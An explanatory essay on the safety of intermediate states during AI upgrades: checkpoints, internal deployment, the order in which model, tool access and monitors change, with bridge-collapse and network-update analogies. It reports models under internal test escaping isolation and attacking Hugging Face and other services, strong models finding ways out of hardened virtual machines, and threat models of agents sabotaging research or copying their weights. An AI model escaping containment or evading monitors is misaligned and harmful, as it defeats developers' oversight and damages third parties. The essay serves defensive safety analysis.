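# Safety of intermediate states when AI systems are upgraded and rolled out in stages

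## How a frontier model is built, tested and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what developers can currently build. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic replace theirs every few months. Each upgrade has an intended end state, which is a finished model with chosen tools, permissions and protections. An intermediate state is any configuration the system passes through on the way that nobody plans to keep, however briefly it exists. For example, a partly trained model may sit on a company's servers for weeks, or testers may switch the protections off to measure what the model can do without them.

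Developers publish safety results mainly for the end state, and it is unclear how far those results apply to the states before it. Structural engineers check the stages of construction as well as the finished structure, because a half-built bridge carries different loads on different supports and can fall even if the completed design is sound. Extending this practice to AI rests on an analogy rather than an established method, and it has to start from how developers make a model.

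### From raw data to saved checkpoints

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides developing and releasing a model into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring and updates. In practice, the stages overlap.

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training means adjusting the weights. During pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

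Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training to adjust how the model behaves. Developers might train the model on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that earned a reward. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A model's abilities can therefore change a good deal long after the expensive first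 training run has ended.

Throughout training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Each checkpoint is a complete working model, even though training is unfinished. Anyone who holds the file can run it, copy it or train it further in another direction. Checkpoints also don't form a single sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April, mentions different versions that existed during training, including a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Researchers use helpful-only models, which comply with any request, to find out what a model can do when it does not refuse. An upgrade in progress therefore consists of several related models, only one of which is the intended product.

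### From staff use to general release

Customers can't use a model's weights on their own, so developers combine one or more models with other software, a step called system integration. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Developers also add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, call tools and work through a task over many steps. A model with scaffolding and a goal is an AI agent.

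The developer's own staff usually get the system first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. It notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later.

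Even then, Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Other limited releases last only a few days. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, selected organisations received that model first in September, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers got it over the next few days.

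Developers continue to fine-tune models and connect them to new sources of information after general release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and by the end of the month had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

### The model, its access and its safeguards

An upgrade can change three separate things, and it helps to keep them apart.

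- **The model** is the set of weights. It changes whenever training continues or someone substitutes another checkpoint.
- **Access** is what the model can reach: its tools, the networks open to it, and the credentials that let it into other systems.
- **Safeguards and monitors** are the protections around the model. Safeguards include classifiers that block requests, the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of whatever the user types) and review of the model's actions. A monitor watches the model's reasoning or actions, and raises an alert or stops them.

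A model's weights and the software around them can change independently. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, describes two configurations of the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers that detect cybersecurity work and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came entirely from the software around the weights.

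A model's access can change just as sharply. OpenAI set out its current procedure in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models train in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Once a model has passed a safety review, employees can use it, and it can access the internet and company systems. The model can therefore do more after the review, even if its weights have not changed.

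Suppose an upgrade replaces the model, its permissions and its monitors, and each has only an old and a new setting. Of the eight possible combinations, one is the old system and one is the finished upgrade, which leaves six possible intermediate states. If the changes happen one at a time, the upgrade passes through two of the six, and the order of the changes determines which two. A new model with new permissions under the old monitors poses a different hazard from an old model under monitors installed before the new model. Real upgrades have many more settings, and some of them change gradually.

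### What developers check today

The main public record of a safety check is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model. Cards now run to hundreds of pages and cover, among other things, whether the model could help someone make biological weapons or attack computer systems, how often it complies with harmful requests, and whether it takes actions that nobody authorised.

Nearly all of this testing concerns the finished model. Anthropic states that every evaluation in the Mythos Preview card used the final snapshot with safeguards included, unless the card says otherwise. The exceptions include some behaviour of earlier snapshots and some tests of the helpful-only version. The Anthropic card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also uses final snapshots by default, and its testers chose between the two configurations depending on what they wanted to learn. OpenAI ran some of its evaluations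 of GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour was acceptable before other safeguards were applied.

Evaluators test even the final version in parts, with the bare model in one test and the model behind its safeguards in another. Concentrating on the final version still makes sense, because millions of people will use it and a result from a checkpoint halfway through training may be out of date a week later. However, safety problems can also arise in the versions that nobody reports on.

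### METR's argument about risk before deployment

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued against relying on pre-release tests. It noted that crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys take place before sale, which works because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model, however, can endanger people who never use it, even while its developer only possesses it or runs it in-house. METR described three ways this could happen.

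Someone could steal the weights, and a test of how the model treats its users does little to protect them. Employees could misuse the model, and a test run after they start using it comes too late to stop them. The model could also pursue goals its developers did not intend. METR had in mind agents that sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company's control, and it noted that this could happen during training or fine-tuning, before there is a finished model to test.

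A footnote adds that withdrawing a model from public or staff use ends the risk from that use. Stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights are still on the company's machines. That risk begins once the weights are worth stealing and lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Better tests do not answer this argument, because it is about timing. Even a perfect evaluation on release day would come after months in which the model existed and was perhaps already in use. The argument leaves open how much happens in those months. METR pointed to no actual incident in 2025, and a reader could fairly have replied that models were then too weak for it to matter. A later incident answers that objection for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models under internal test in 2026, with reduced safeguards, got past the controls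 isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident is not evidence about theft or misuse by employees, so METR's case on those risks still rests on reasoning.

METR wanted developers to keep pre-release testing, which it thought probably necessary, but also to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted stronger security for weights and better monitoring inside companies. Developers have since done some of this. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before making Mythos Preview widely available to staff, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted checkpoints, monitored all use of the model with tools, and made the model available internally only if it passed alignment tests. In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards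 safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, though it called full safety cases (complete, evidence-based arguments about risk) something to aspire to.

METR's description of the industry is therefore dated, but its reasoning still holds. Moving a check earlier shortens the unchecked period but doesn't eliminate it, because a review just before staff start using a model cannot prevent anything that went wrong in training.

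### How internal deployment differs

Stix, Pistillo and most of their colleagues work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They explain in more detail than METR why a model used by staff might carry different risks from the same model on sale, and they identify three differences. They say part of their account is speculative, because outsiders see so little of what happens inside the companies.

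Safeguards may be weaker while a model is used internally than after its release to customers. A developer can start using the model before adding the protections that customers will see, and staff have a reason to prefer working without them because safeguards often reduce capability somewhat. The company's reputation is also at less risk when only employees use the model.

Insiders also have privileged access to the system. For example, they may be able to rewrite the system prompt, which few customers could do. Stix and colleagues imagine access for the whole company, selected teams or a handful of executives, and add that the user may be another AI system. The model may also have permissions that no customer would grant it. In the most worrying case, it can read and change the code used to train or oversee itself or its successor.

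Finally, there are privileged applications, which range from helping with everyday queries, to taking on part of a project, to acting as a "virtual worker" that makes decisions by itself. Apollo is most concerned about their use in AI research, where the system helps build the next model.

Internal systems often run with fewer restrictions than released ones, as Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, citing the research use of helpful-only models. But internal safeguards are not always weaker. OpenAI built its monitoring for misaligned behaviour for internal use first, then based its monitoring of customers' use of GPT-6 Astra on it, so for a time staff use had the stronger protection in that respect. It is safer to call the two sets of safeguards different, which is enough to mean that tests of one don't cover the other.

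Kwon and Casper note that commercial products have versions because customers want stability, whereas developers can keep fine-tuning an internal system and connecting it to other systems, with no natural point at which to review it. The system in use may therefore differ from the one that passed a review a month earlier. Use also reveals problems that tests do not, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) after a limited internal trial exposed failures its evaluations had missed.

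How much an intermediate state matters depends on whether harm can occur during it, whether its effects can outlast it (such as a stolen copy of the weights or a habit learned in training), and whether it can reveal something about the model that is hidden in the end state.

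## Why a safe end state does not make the way there safe

Structural engineers judge safety by comparing the demand that loads place on a structure with the most the structure can resist. *Steel Buildings in Europe*, a design guide, requires the design effect of the loads on each part to stay at or below that part's design resistance. The same comparison can describe an AI upgrade if D(t) stands for the demand on the safeguards at time t, and R(t) for the most they can hold. The system is safe at time t if

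D(t) ≤ R(t)

and the upgrade is safe if this is true at every moment from its start to its end. A check of the old system covers the first moment and a check of the finished one covers the last. Neither puts any limit on D or R in between.

Figures for the start and end states can show that the whole upgrade is safe when demand only rises and the safeguards never get weaker. Demand is then highest at the end and resistance is lowest at the start, so every state in between is safe if the old safeguards would be enough for the finished system. But developers often strengthen safeguards because the old ones would not be enough for the new model. Some intermediate states, such as a helpful-only model, can also demand more of the safeguards than the finished product does.

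### A floor slab four days after casting

On 2 March 1973, part of an unfinished apartment tower at Skyline Plaza in Fairfax County, Virginia, collapsed through its full height and brought down the adjoining parking garage. Fourteen workers died and 34 were injured. *Investigation of the Skyline Plaza Collapse in Fairfax County, Virginia* (Leyendecker and Fattal, 1977), the official inquiry, concluded that the failure began at the 23rd floor. Workers had been pouring concrete for the 24th floor while others removed the props under the 23rd, where the concrete was four days old.

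Without props, the 23rd-floor slab had to carry its own weight of 80 pounds per square foot, another 80 of fresh concrete above it, and 5 of formwork. To avoid breaking around its columns, it needed a concrete strength of up to about 1,920 pounds per square inch (psi). The investigators estimated that the concrete had reached only 960 to 1,440 psi after four cold days. Workers disagreed about how many props had been removed, so the investigators also analysed a partial removal. In that case, the slab still needed 1,819 psi at the worst column.

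The slab's design strength was 3,000 psi, which this kind of concrete should reach after 28 days. Leyendecker and Fattal repeated the calculation with that figure and the same load, and the slab held at every column they examined. A check that assumed fully hardened concrete would therefore have missed the danger. That afternoon, the floor above put an unusually high load on the slab while its concrete was still young and unusually weak.

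Formichi (2008) cites this collapse in *EN 1991*, a presentation on the European standard for loads during construction. Under the standard, engineers verify selected stages of the work using the shape and strength of the partly completed structure at each stage. The current edition, BSI's *Eurocode 1* (2026), also separates loads that exist only during construction, such as workers and their equipment, from loads like wind that continue afterwards but may have different values during construction.

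### What changes when the structure is an AI system

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a requirement similar to the inequality D(t) ≤ R(t). It says that the company's standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of" the risks of developing and testing models internally. OpenAI did not write this as a formula, and the analogy is loose because nobody can yet measure either side in a unit like psi.

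The analogy also needs an adjustment for AI. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) assumes that a structure's capacity can be separated from the demand on it. That is reasonable for a slab, whose strength doesn't depend on who is standing on it. But a monitor may work well on one model and badly on another, and a capable model may look for the monitor's weak points. R(t) therefore has to mean what the safeguards can withstand from the particular model running at time t.

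Each intermediate state must also satisfy more than one inequality. Engineers check separately whether a structure will topple and whether its parts will break. Similarly, spare strength in one AI safeguard may not make up for a shortfall in another. For example, a sandbox that keeps a model off the internet does not stop an employee from copying the weights.

When D and R are uncertain, we need to estimate the probability of failure. *Time-variant reliability using time-dependent surrogate models* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a system is in a failed state at one instant from the probability that it fails at any time during an interval. The probability over the interval is at least as large as the probability at any instant within it, and can be much larger. A release-day evaluation provides evidence about one instant, but estimating the risk of an upgrade requires the probability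 over the interval, which is also the starting point for calculating expected harm stage by stage.

### Three changes and six orders

The upgrade described earlier, with eight possible configurations, shows how much the order matters. Its three changes are a stronger model (M), wider tool access (T) and a new monitor (G). A developer can make them in six orders. In the table, "M + T" means the stronger model with wider tool access, still under the old monitor.

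Suppose the new model (M) is unsafe without the new monitor (G), and every other configuration is safe. The unsafe configurations are then M and M + T. An order is safe if it avoids both, so G has to come before M. Three of the six orders meet that condition.

| Order of changes | Intermediate states | If M is unsafe without G | If G also cannot watch the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, T, G | M, then M + T | Unsafe | Unsafe |
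| M, G, T | M, then M + G | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| T, M, G | T, then M + T | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| T, G, M | T, then T + G | Safe | Unsafe |
| G, M, T | G, then M + G | Safe | Unsafe |
| G, T, M | G, then T + G | Safe | Unsafe |

All six orders have the same start and end states, so checking the end state gives the same result for each.

The number of safe orders depends on the rule. Suppose instead that the old monitor can handle the new model or the new tools, but not both. Then only M + T is unsafe, and four orders avoid it. This version is easier to get wrong, because a team that tests each change separately on the old system will find no problems.

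The last column of the table returns to the original rule, but G now replaces the old monitor and cannot watch the old model. This could happen in practice, because OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and a detector built for one model's internals may not work on another's. Installing G first leaves the old model without adequate monitoring, while installing M first leaves the new model under a monitor that cannot contain it. Moving T earlier or later makes no difference, so no order is safe, even though the old system and the finished upgrade both are.

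The solution is to run both monitors together temporarily. The developer installs the new monitor beside the old one, switches the model, and then retires the old monitor. Tool access can widen at any point in that sequence. There are now four changes, which can be made in 24 orders, and four of those orders are safe. Neither the old system nor the new one includes both monitors.

Temporary measures have drawbacks and need checks of their own. For example, the two monitors might interfere with each other. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it uses to run the monitored models, so two monitors that each added this much would add about 40% while both were running. A developer could avoid the overlap by shutting the system down, changing the model and monitor, and restarting, but that is also a temporary measure, and it interrupts service.

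### The same problem in computer networks

Network engineers face this problem whenever they change the rules that direct traffic, and they can define safety precisely enough to prove results about it. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) require a network's safety conditions to hold at every moment of a change, because a network can pass through unsafe configurations on its way to a correct final one.

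The smallest example, from Foerster's *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees* (2026), has two routers, a and b, that forward traffic towards the same destination. The old rules and the new rules each deliver all the traffic. But the old rule at a sends traffic to b, and the new rule at b sends traffic to a, so traffic circles between them if b changes first. Changing a first avoids the problem.

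In some networks, every order of updating the switches fails. *Toward Synthesis of Network Updates* (Noyes, Warszawski and colleagues, 2014) describes a ring of switches that sends traffic clockwise and has to start sending it anticlockwise. Whichever switch changes first, its neighbour sends some traffic straight back. The solution is to split the change into smaller ones, reversing the traffic for one destination at a time. In another of the paper's examples, the operator gives one switch a temporary setting, updates a firewall, and then changes the switch again. Computer scientists have developed general methods for finding such compatible steps.

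Starting all the changes at once doesn't avoid intermediate states, because on a system spread over many machines, changes that start together don't finish together. Foerster therefore counts a group of simultaneous changes as safe only if every partly finished combination is safe. Ten changes have 1,022 possible intermediate configurations, and any of them might occur if all ten changes start together and can finish in any order. If the developer instead makes the changes one at a time in a fixed order, only nine of those configurations will occur, and only nine need checking.

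Finding a good plan can be harder than checking one. Foerster proves that deciding whether a network can change safely in two rounds is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, although checking a proposed plan is quick. This result applies to routing rules and not directly to AI upgrades, but in both cases a written sequence gives reviewers something definite to check.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which configurations are unsafe. With AI, a developer may learn only after installing M that it depends on G. That is roughly what happened in OpenAI's limited internal trial of a long-running model. When failures appeared, OpenAI paused access, built a new monitoring system and replayed some of the earlier cases with the new protections. The protections caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.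 The company then restored limited access (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). OpenAI put G before M on the second attempt, but it needed the first attempt, with M before G, to discover that the order mattered.

### The case for checking only the end state

A half-built car on a production line may have no brakes, but it endangers nobody because nobody can drive it. When the car is complete, a brake test will find bad brakes whatever caused them. The factory therefore doesn't need to certify that the car is safe at every stage.

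A developer could argue the same way about a model. A checkpoint can't do harm if it can't reach anything, and if a fault is easy to detect in the final model, there is no need to trace it back through training. Checking thousands of checkpoints would also take staff and computation away from the model that people will use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* took a similar approach to all but the most dangerous systems. It required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models that reached "Critical" capability.

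The argument is sound if both of its conditions are met, though each is stricter than it looks.

**No access.** This condition holds when the model cannot reach outside networks, credentials, other computing jobs, or the systems that train and monitor it. It also requires that nobody can take the weights and that nobody acts on the model's output, for instance by running code it has written. D(t) is then zero, however weak the other safeguards are.

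Isolation fails if any of those routes is open, including routes the developer believes it has closed. The models that escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Full isolation was also not the norm. OpenAI said only in October 2026 that it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new isolation, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

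Someone also has to confirm that the isolation holds while the intermediate state exists, because a test of the finished model cannot show whether a sandbox leaked three months earlier. Isolation may replace many checks with one, but that check must still be made on an intermediate state.

**Easy to test.** This condition holds when testing the final model would reliably reveal the property if it were present, and when the tested model is the one people will use, with the same access and safeguards. A fairly good example is whether a model answers plainly worded requests for dangerous information, since testers can send it thousands of them and count how many it answers. If the final model refuses them all, it hardly matters that a checkpoint from the middle of training answered some of them.

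The condition fails when a behaviour appears only in circumstances that the tests do not reproduce. For example, OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during extended work, where its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. The condition also fails for hazards that become harder to test for as training continues.

A developer needs to prevent harm from intermediate checkpoints as well as make the final model safe, because meeting one condition does not ensure the other. Suppose a checkpoint with internet access attacks another company's servers, and further training then removes the tendency, as thorough tests confirm. The final model is safe, but that does not undo the attack. Now suppose a perfectly isolated checkpoint develops a harmful tendency that no available test can detect. The sandbox keeps it from harming anyone, but later versions inherit its weights, so the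 tendency may still be there when the developer connects the finished model to the internet.

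## Bridges that fell while they were being built

The slab at Skyline Plaza failed because workers removed its props and loaded it before the concrete had fully hardened. It would have held if they had waited. Other structures fall during construction because their design is wrong, and construction puts the first serious load on the faulty part.

A competent check of the finished structure should find a design fault before building starts. Only a check of the construction stage itself can reveal a dangerous erection method, because the finished structure may still be sound on paper. Investigations of four bridge collapses found both kinds of failure, sometimes in the same bridge.

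### Milford Haven, June 1970

The bridge near Milford Haven in Wales was a steel box girder, a hollow beam made of welded plates. Its builders used the free cantilever method, adding each new box to the end of the last so that the girder reached out from a pier with nothing under its tip. On 2 June 1970, one span extended 61 metres over the River Cleddau when it buckled over its support and collapsed, according to Engineers Ireland. Four workers died, and *Milford Haven Bridge*, from Grace's Guide, records five injured.

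A diaphragm gave way. This plate runs across the inside of the box and passes the girder's weight down into the pier. The BBC's *Cleddau Bridge disaster* reports that the diaphragm was too thin.

A simplified calculation shows why this stage was hard on the diaphragm. Take a uniform girder that weighs w per metre, rests on two supports L metres apart, and extends a further a metres beyond one of them. Balancing the turning forces about the far support gives the load on the near one:

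R = w(L + a)² / 2L

If the overhang is as long as the span behind it, R is 2wL. In a finished bridge with many equal spans, an inner pier carries only about wL of the girder's weight, because the next pier takes its share. The pier therefore carries about twice as much of the girder's weight during construction as it does afterward. Real girders are not uniform, and finished bridges also carry traffic, but the extra load from an overhang can be large.

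The designers had analysed the bridge, but their model could not predict the collapse because it did not represent the buckling of thin plates, according to the Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Structural design failures*. Grace'sGuide reports that engineers at the British Aircraft Corporation later ran a simulation, which suggested that the load on the diaphragms could have been twice their buckling load.

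Engineers Ireland describes a sudden buckle rather than weeks of visible damage, so the case offers little evidence about how people respond to warnings. The collapse did not lead to its own royal commission, but in November 1970, after a second collapse, the British government appointed the Merrison Committee, a technical committee on both disasters. Hansard (1970) records its task as deciding whether the design and erection method of other large box girder bridges needed to be re-examined. The committee's final report in 1973 set out new rules for design and workmanship.

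### West Gate, October 1970

The second collapse happened in Melbourne shortly before noon on 15 October 1970, when a 112-metre span of the West Gate Bridge fell and killed 35 people. Some were on their lunch break beneath the span and others were working on or inside the girder, according to Create, an Australian engineering magazine. Freeman Fox & Partners had designed this bridge and the one at Milford Haven.

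Google Arts & Culture's *Disaster At West Gate* reports that the Australian royal commission identified two causes, Freeman Fox's structural design and the unusual construction method used by the original contractor, World Services and Construction. The contractor assembled the span as two half-girders, each half the bridge's width, lifted them separately, and planned to join them along the middle. This made each lift lighter, but until the halves were joined, the thin top plate of each had a long free edge that the other half would later hold in place.

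Builders give a girder a slight upward curve, called camber, to allow for sagging. The camber of the two halves did not match, and at the west end one half stood 11.4 centimetres higher than the other. The engineers proposed pressing the higher half down with ten concrete blocks of about eight tonnes each.

A span supported at both ends bends downward under load, which squeezes the top and stretches the bottom. The half-girder's own weight was already squeezing its top plate, and the blocks squeezed it further until it buckled. The buckle was a sign that this part of the structure had reached its limit, but the engineers on site treated it as an obstacle to finishing the joint. The two halves were already partly connected when workers began to straighten the plate.

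Workers undid bolts in a splice across the top plate, hoping the loosened plates would slide over each other and lie flat. But the bolts were transmitting the compression from one plate to the next. As the workers removed them, the load moved to the remaining bolts and the neighbouring parts of the plate, which could not carry it, and the span collapsed.

After the original mistake, the structure passed through two improvised states, each an attempt to correct the one before. First it had tonnes of concrete on half a girder, and then it had a weakened splice in a plate that had already buckled. The royal commission found that Freeman Fox had not properly checked whether the contractor's erection proposals were safe, so the trouble began with a method that nobody had adequately analysed.

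The commission also concluded that the completed bridge would have had too small a margin of safety, so West Gate is a mixed case, although the collapse is hard to imagine without the half-girders, the blocks and the missing bolts. The commission criticised everyone involved, including the bridge authority and the contractors, but according to Andrew May's entry on the bridge in an encyclopedia of Melbourne, it laid the blame squarely on Freeman Fox.

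### Quebec, August 1907

The Quebec Bridge was to have a clear span of 548.6 metres over the St Lawrence River, longer than that of any earlier cantilever bridge. Two arms would extend towards each other from the main piers and hold up a suspended span between them. By August 1907, workers were building the southern half of the suspended span out from the tip of the southern arm. Each new piece added weight far from the pier and increased the compression in the lower chords, the heavy steel members along the bottom of the truss.

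On 29 August, a lower chord near the main pier buckled, followed by the matching chord on the other side, and the structure fell within about 15 seconds. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* gives the death toll as 75, with 11 survivors among the workers on the span.

The engineers had calculated the stresses for this stage and believed they were well below the maximum the chords would eventually have to bear. According to the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), those calculations rested on two errors. The designers had underestimated the bridge's own weight and never revised the figure, and they had made the chords too weak. Each chord consisted of four deep, narrow ribs tied together by small diagonal bars called latticing, and the latticing near the pier could not hold the ribs in line.

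Warnings came for more than two months. In June, inspectors found ribs that did not line up where two chords met, and Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer in New York, replied that it was not serious. In early August they reported bent ribs at another joint, and letters were exchanged about the cause. Cooper suspected that something had struck the chords. John Deans, chief engineer of the builder, the Phoenix Bridge Company, thought the ribs had been bent in the workshop. Norman McLure, the inspector on site, was sure they had bent after the chords came under load.

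On 27 August, McLure measured the chord that would fail two days later. Engineers Ireland reports that its bend had grown from 19 to 57 millimetres. McLure told Cooper that the earlier measurement was little more than a week old, and that work would not continue until he had instructions.

Work did continue. The foreman, Benjamin Yenser, had announced that he would stop, but he changed his mind overnight and moved a travelling crane further out. Edward Hoare, the bridge company's chief engineer, accepted the decision because he thought the extra stress was trivial, about 50 pounds per square inch, and that a halt would damage morale and drive the workers away for the rest of the season.

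McLure travelled to New York and saw Cooper late on the morning of 29 August. Cooper, who thought work had already stopped, telegraphed the Phoenix company's office in Pennsylvania: "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts." The telegram arrived at 1:15 pm, and Deans found it at about 3 pm. He arranged to meet McLure but did not halt the work. At the meeting, they decided to wait for a letter due the next morning, and the bridge fell at almost the same minute.

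After 27 August, the only useful response was to get people off the bridge. The Royal Commission did not think anything could have saved the structure by then, because bracing it or taking it down would have put too many lives at risk, but it believed better judgement could have prevented the deaths.

The erection method also contributed. Workers had bolted but not yet riveted many of the chord joints when the weight of the suspended span came onto them. Some joints also lacked a cover plate during riveting. The commission thought these loose joints added to the stresses that broke the latticing. Still, it traced the failure mainly to the design and found that the weight error alone was enough to condemn the bridge. Even with stronger chords, the finished structure would have considerably exceeded the permitted stresses.

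### Miami, March 2018

At Florida International University (FIU), contractors were building a footbridge across an eight-lane road. Its main span was a 950-ton concrete truss, in which a single row of upright and sloping members connected the deck to the canopy above. If one of those members failed, no other part could take over its load. On 15 March 2018 the span fell onto cars waiting at a red light. One worker and five people in the cars died.

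The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) follows the span from the casting yard to the road. The supports and loads changed several times:

- **24 February.** Workers removed the falsework, the temporary framework under the span, so it carried its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud crack and found damage near the north end, where two members (numbers 11 and 12) met the deck.
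- **10 March.** Transporters carried the span to its piers. They held it some distance in from each end, which would have stretched member 11, so tightened steel rods inside the member kept it in compression. Once the span was on its piers, workers released the rods as planned, and the cracks grew markedly.
- **15 March.** Workers tightened the rods again to counter the cracking, a step that was not in the plans. The span fell immediately afterwards.

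The second span and central tower had not yet been built when the first span collapsed, so it stood alone on two piers. Its north end rested on stacks of packing plates, which the builders planned to surround with grout later so that the whole width would rest on the pier. Empty sleeves for steel to be installed later ran through the concrete beside the failing joint. The NTSB concluded that the sleeves and a drainpipe had weakened the joint.

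Tightening the rods made things worse because member 11 sloped at about 32 degrees to the deck. Every 100 pounds of tension in a rod pressed the member down onto the deck with about 53 pounds of force and pushed its base outwards, towards the end of the bridge, with about 85. The downward force increased the friction that helped to hold the member in place. Even under the design's generous assumption that friction could resist a force equal to the downward force, it would have offset only about 53 of the extra 85 pounds pushing outwards.

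The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, thought that tightening the rods would return the bridge to its earlier condition. The NTSB disagreed because the span now had different supports, and tightening the rods could not undo the shift in the joint or the much larger cracks.

By then, some cracks were more than 40 times wider than engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG's responsible engineer nevertheless told a meeting that morning that there was no safety concern. The builder, MCM, had already arranged the retightening as a "rushed request". The firm inspecting the work learned of it only at the meeting and asked for an independent review before the repairs went ahead. Representatives of the university and the state transportation department were also at the meeting, but nobody there closed the road.

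FIGG had modelled this stage, but it designed the joint for a sideways force of less than 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds). After the collapse, federal engineers made four separate models, which all gave between 1,800 and 1,850 kips. FIGG's own model of the completed bridge had given about 2,000, but the firm did not use that figure, and the NTSB could not establish why. FIGG also overestimated how firmly the bridge's weight would clamp the joint together. It provided 4.8 square inches of steel across the joint, about 13 fewer than the joint needed.

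### What the independent reviewer had to check

Florida required an outside firm to verify the footbridge's design because it was an unusual type. FIGG hired Louis Berger, whose engineer modelled the finished bridge as one structure. He did not analyse the construction stages or the joints between members. He told the NTSB that analysing the construction sequence "was not part of our scope" and would have taken much more time.

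The NTSB disagreed about the scope of the review. It found that the national bridge specifications and the state's design guidelines, which both applied, required Louis Berger to analyse the structure during various construction phases. The firm had offered to do the work for $110,000 in ten weeks, then agreed to $61,000 and seven weeks. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope in the contract to match. Louis Berger still certified that the plans met the requirements.

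However, the NTSB's summary also states that no specific guideline called for reviews to include construction stages. The likeliest explanation is that the general standards covered the stages, but the rules for reviewers did not explicitly require them to analyse each one. If so, the stages were within the reviewer's scope, but the requirement was easy to overlook when time and money ran short.

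Failing to check the joints was probably a more serious omission than failing to check the construction stages. A review of the finished bridge that included the joints should have found the weak one, since the finished bridge appeared to place at least as much force on it as the construction stages did. A stage-by-stage review could still have missed it by looking only at the forces within members. The NTSB thought that a rule requiring reviewers to check every joint might have prevented the collapse.

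### Separating the erection method from the design

The test is whether the bridge would have been safe if it had been completed exactly as drawn. The answer is clear for Quebec and Miami, but less clear for the two box girder bridges.

| Bridge | What the erection stage added | What was wrong with the design | Would a sound check of the finished bridge have found the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven | A long overhang that increased the load above the pier | Diaphragm too thin | Possibly |
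| West Gate | Separate half-girders, concrete blocks and removed bolts | Safety margins too small even when complete | It would have found the small margins, but not the danger of removing the bolts |
| Quebec | Chord joints not fully riveted | Chords too weak and the bridge's weight underestimated | Yes |
| Miami | Retightened rods, empty sleeves and temporary supports | Joint far too weak | Yes, if it included the joints |

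It is uncertain whether the Milford Haven bridge fell only because it was unfinished. The overhang clearly raised the load, but the inquiry also recommended extra steel to strengthen the bridge, which suggests that the original design would have had too little safety margin even in service.

People died during construction in Quebec and Miami, but better checks of the finished design could have stopped both projects much earlier. These collapses are therefore weaker evidence for checking intermediate stages than West Gate and Skyline Plaza. Incidents during AI upgrades should also be sorted by whether the fault remains in the finished model, because retesting that model helps only if it does.

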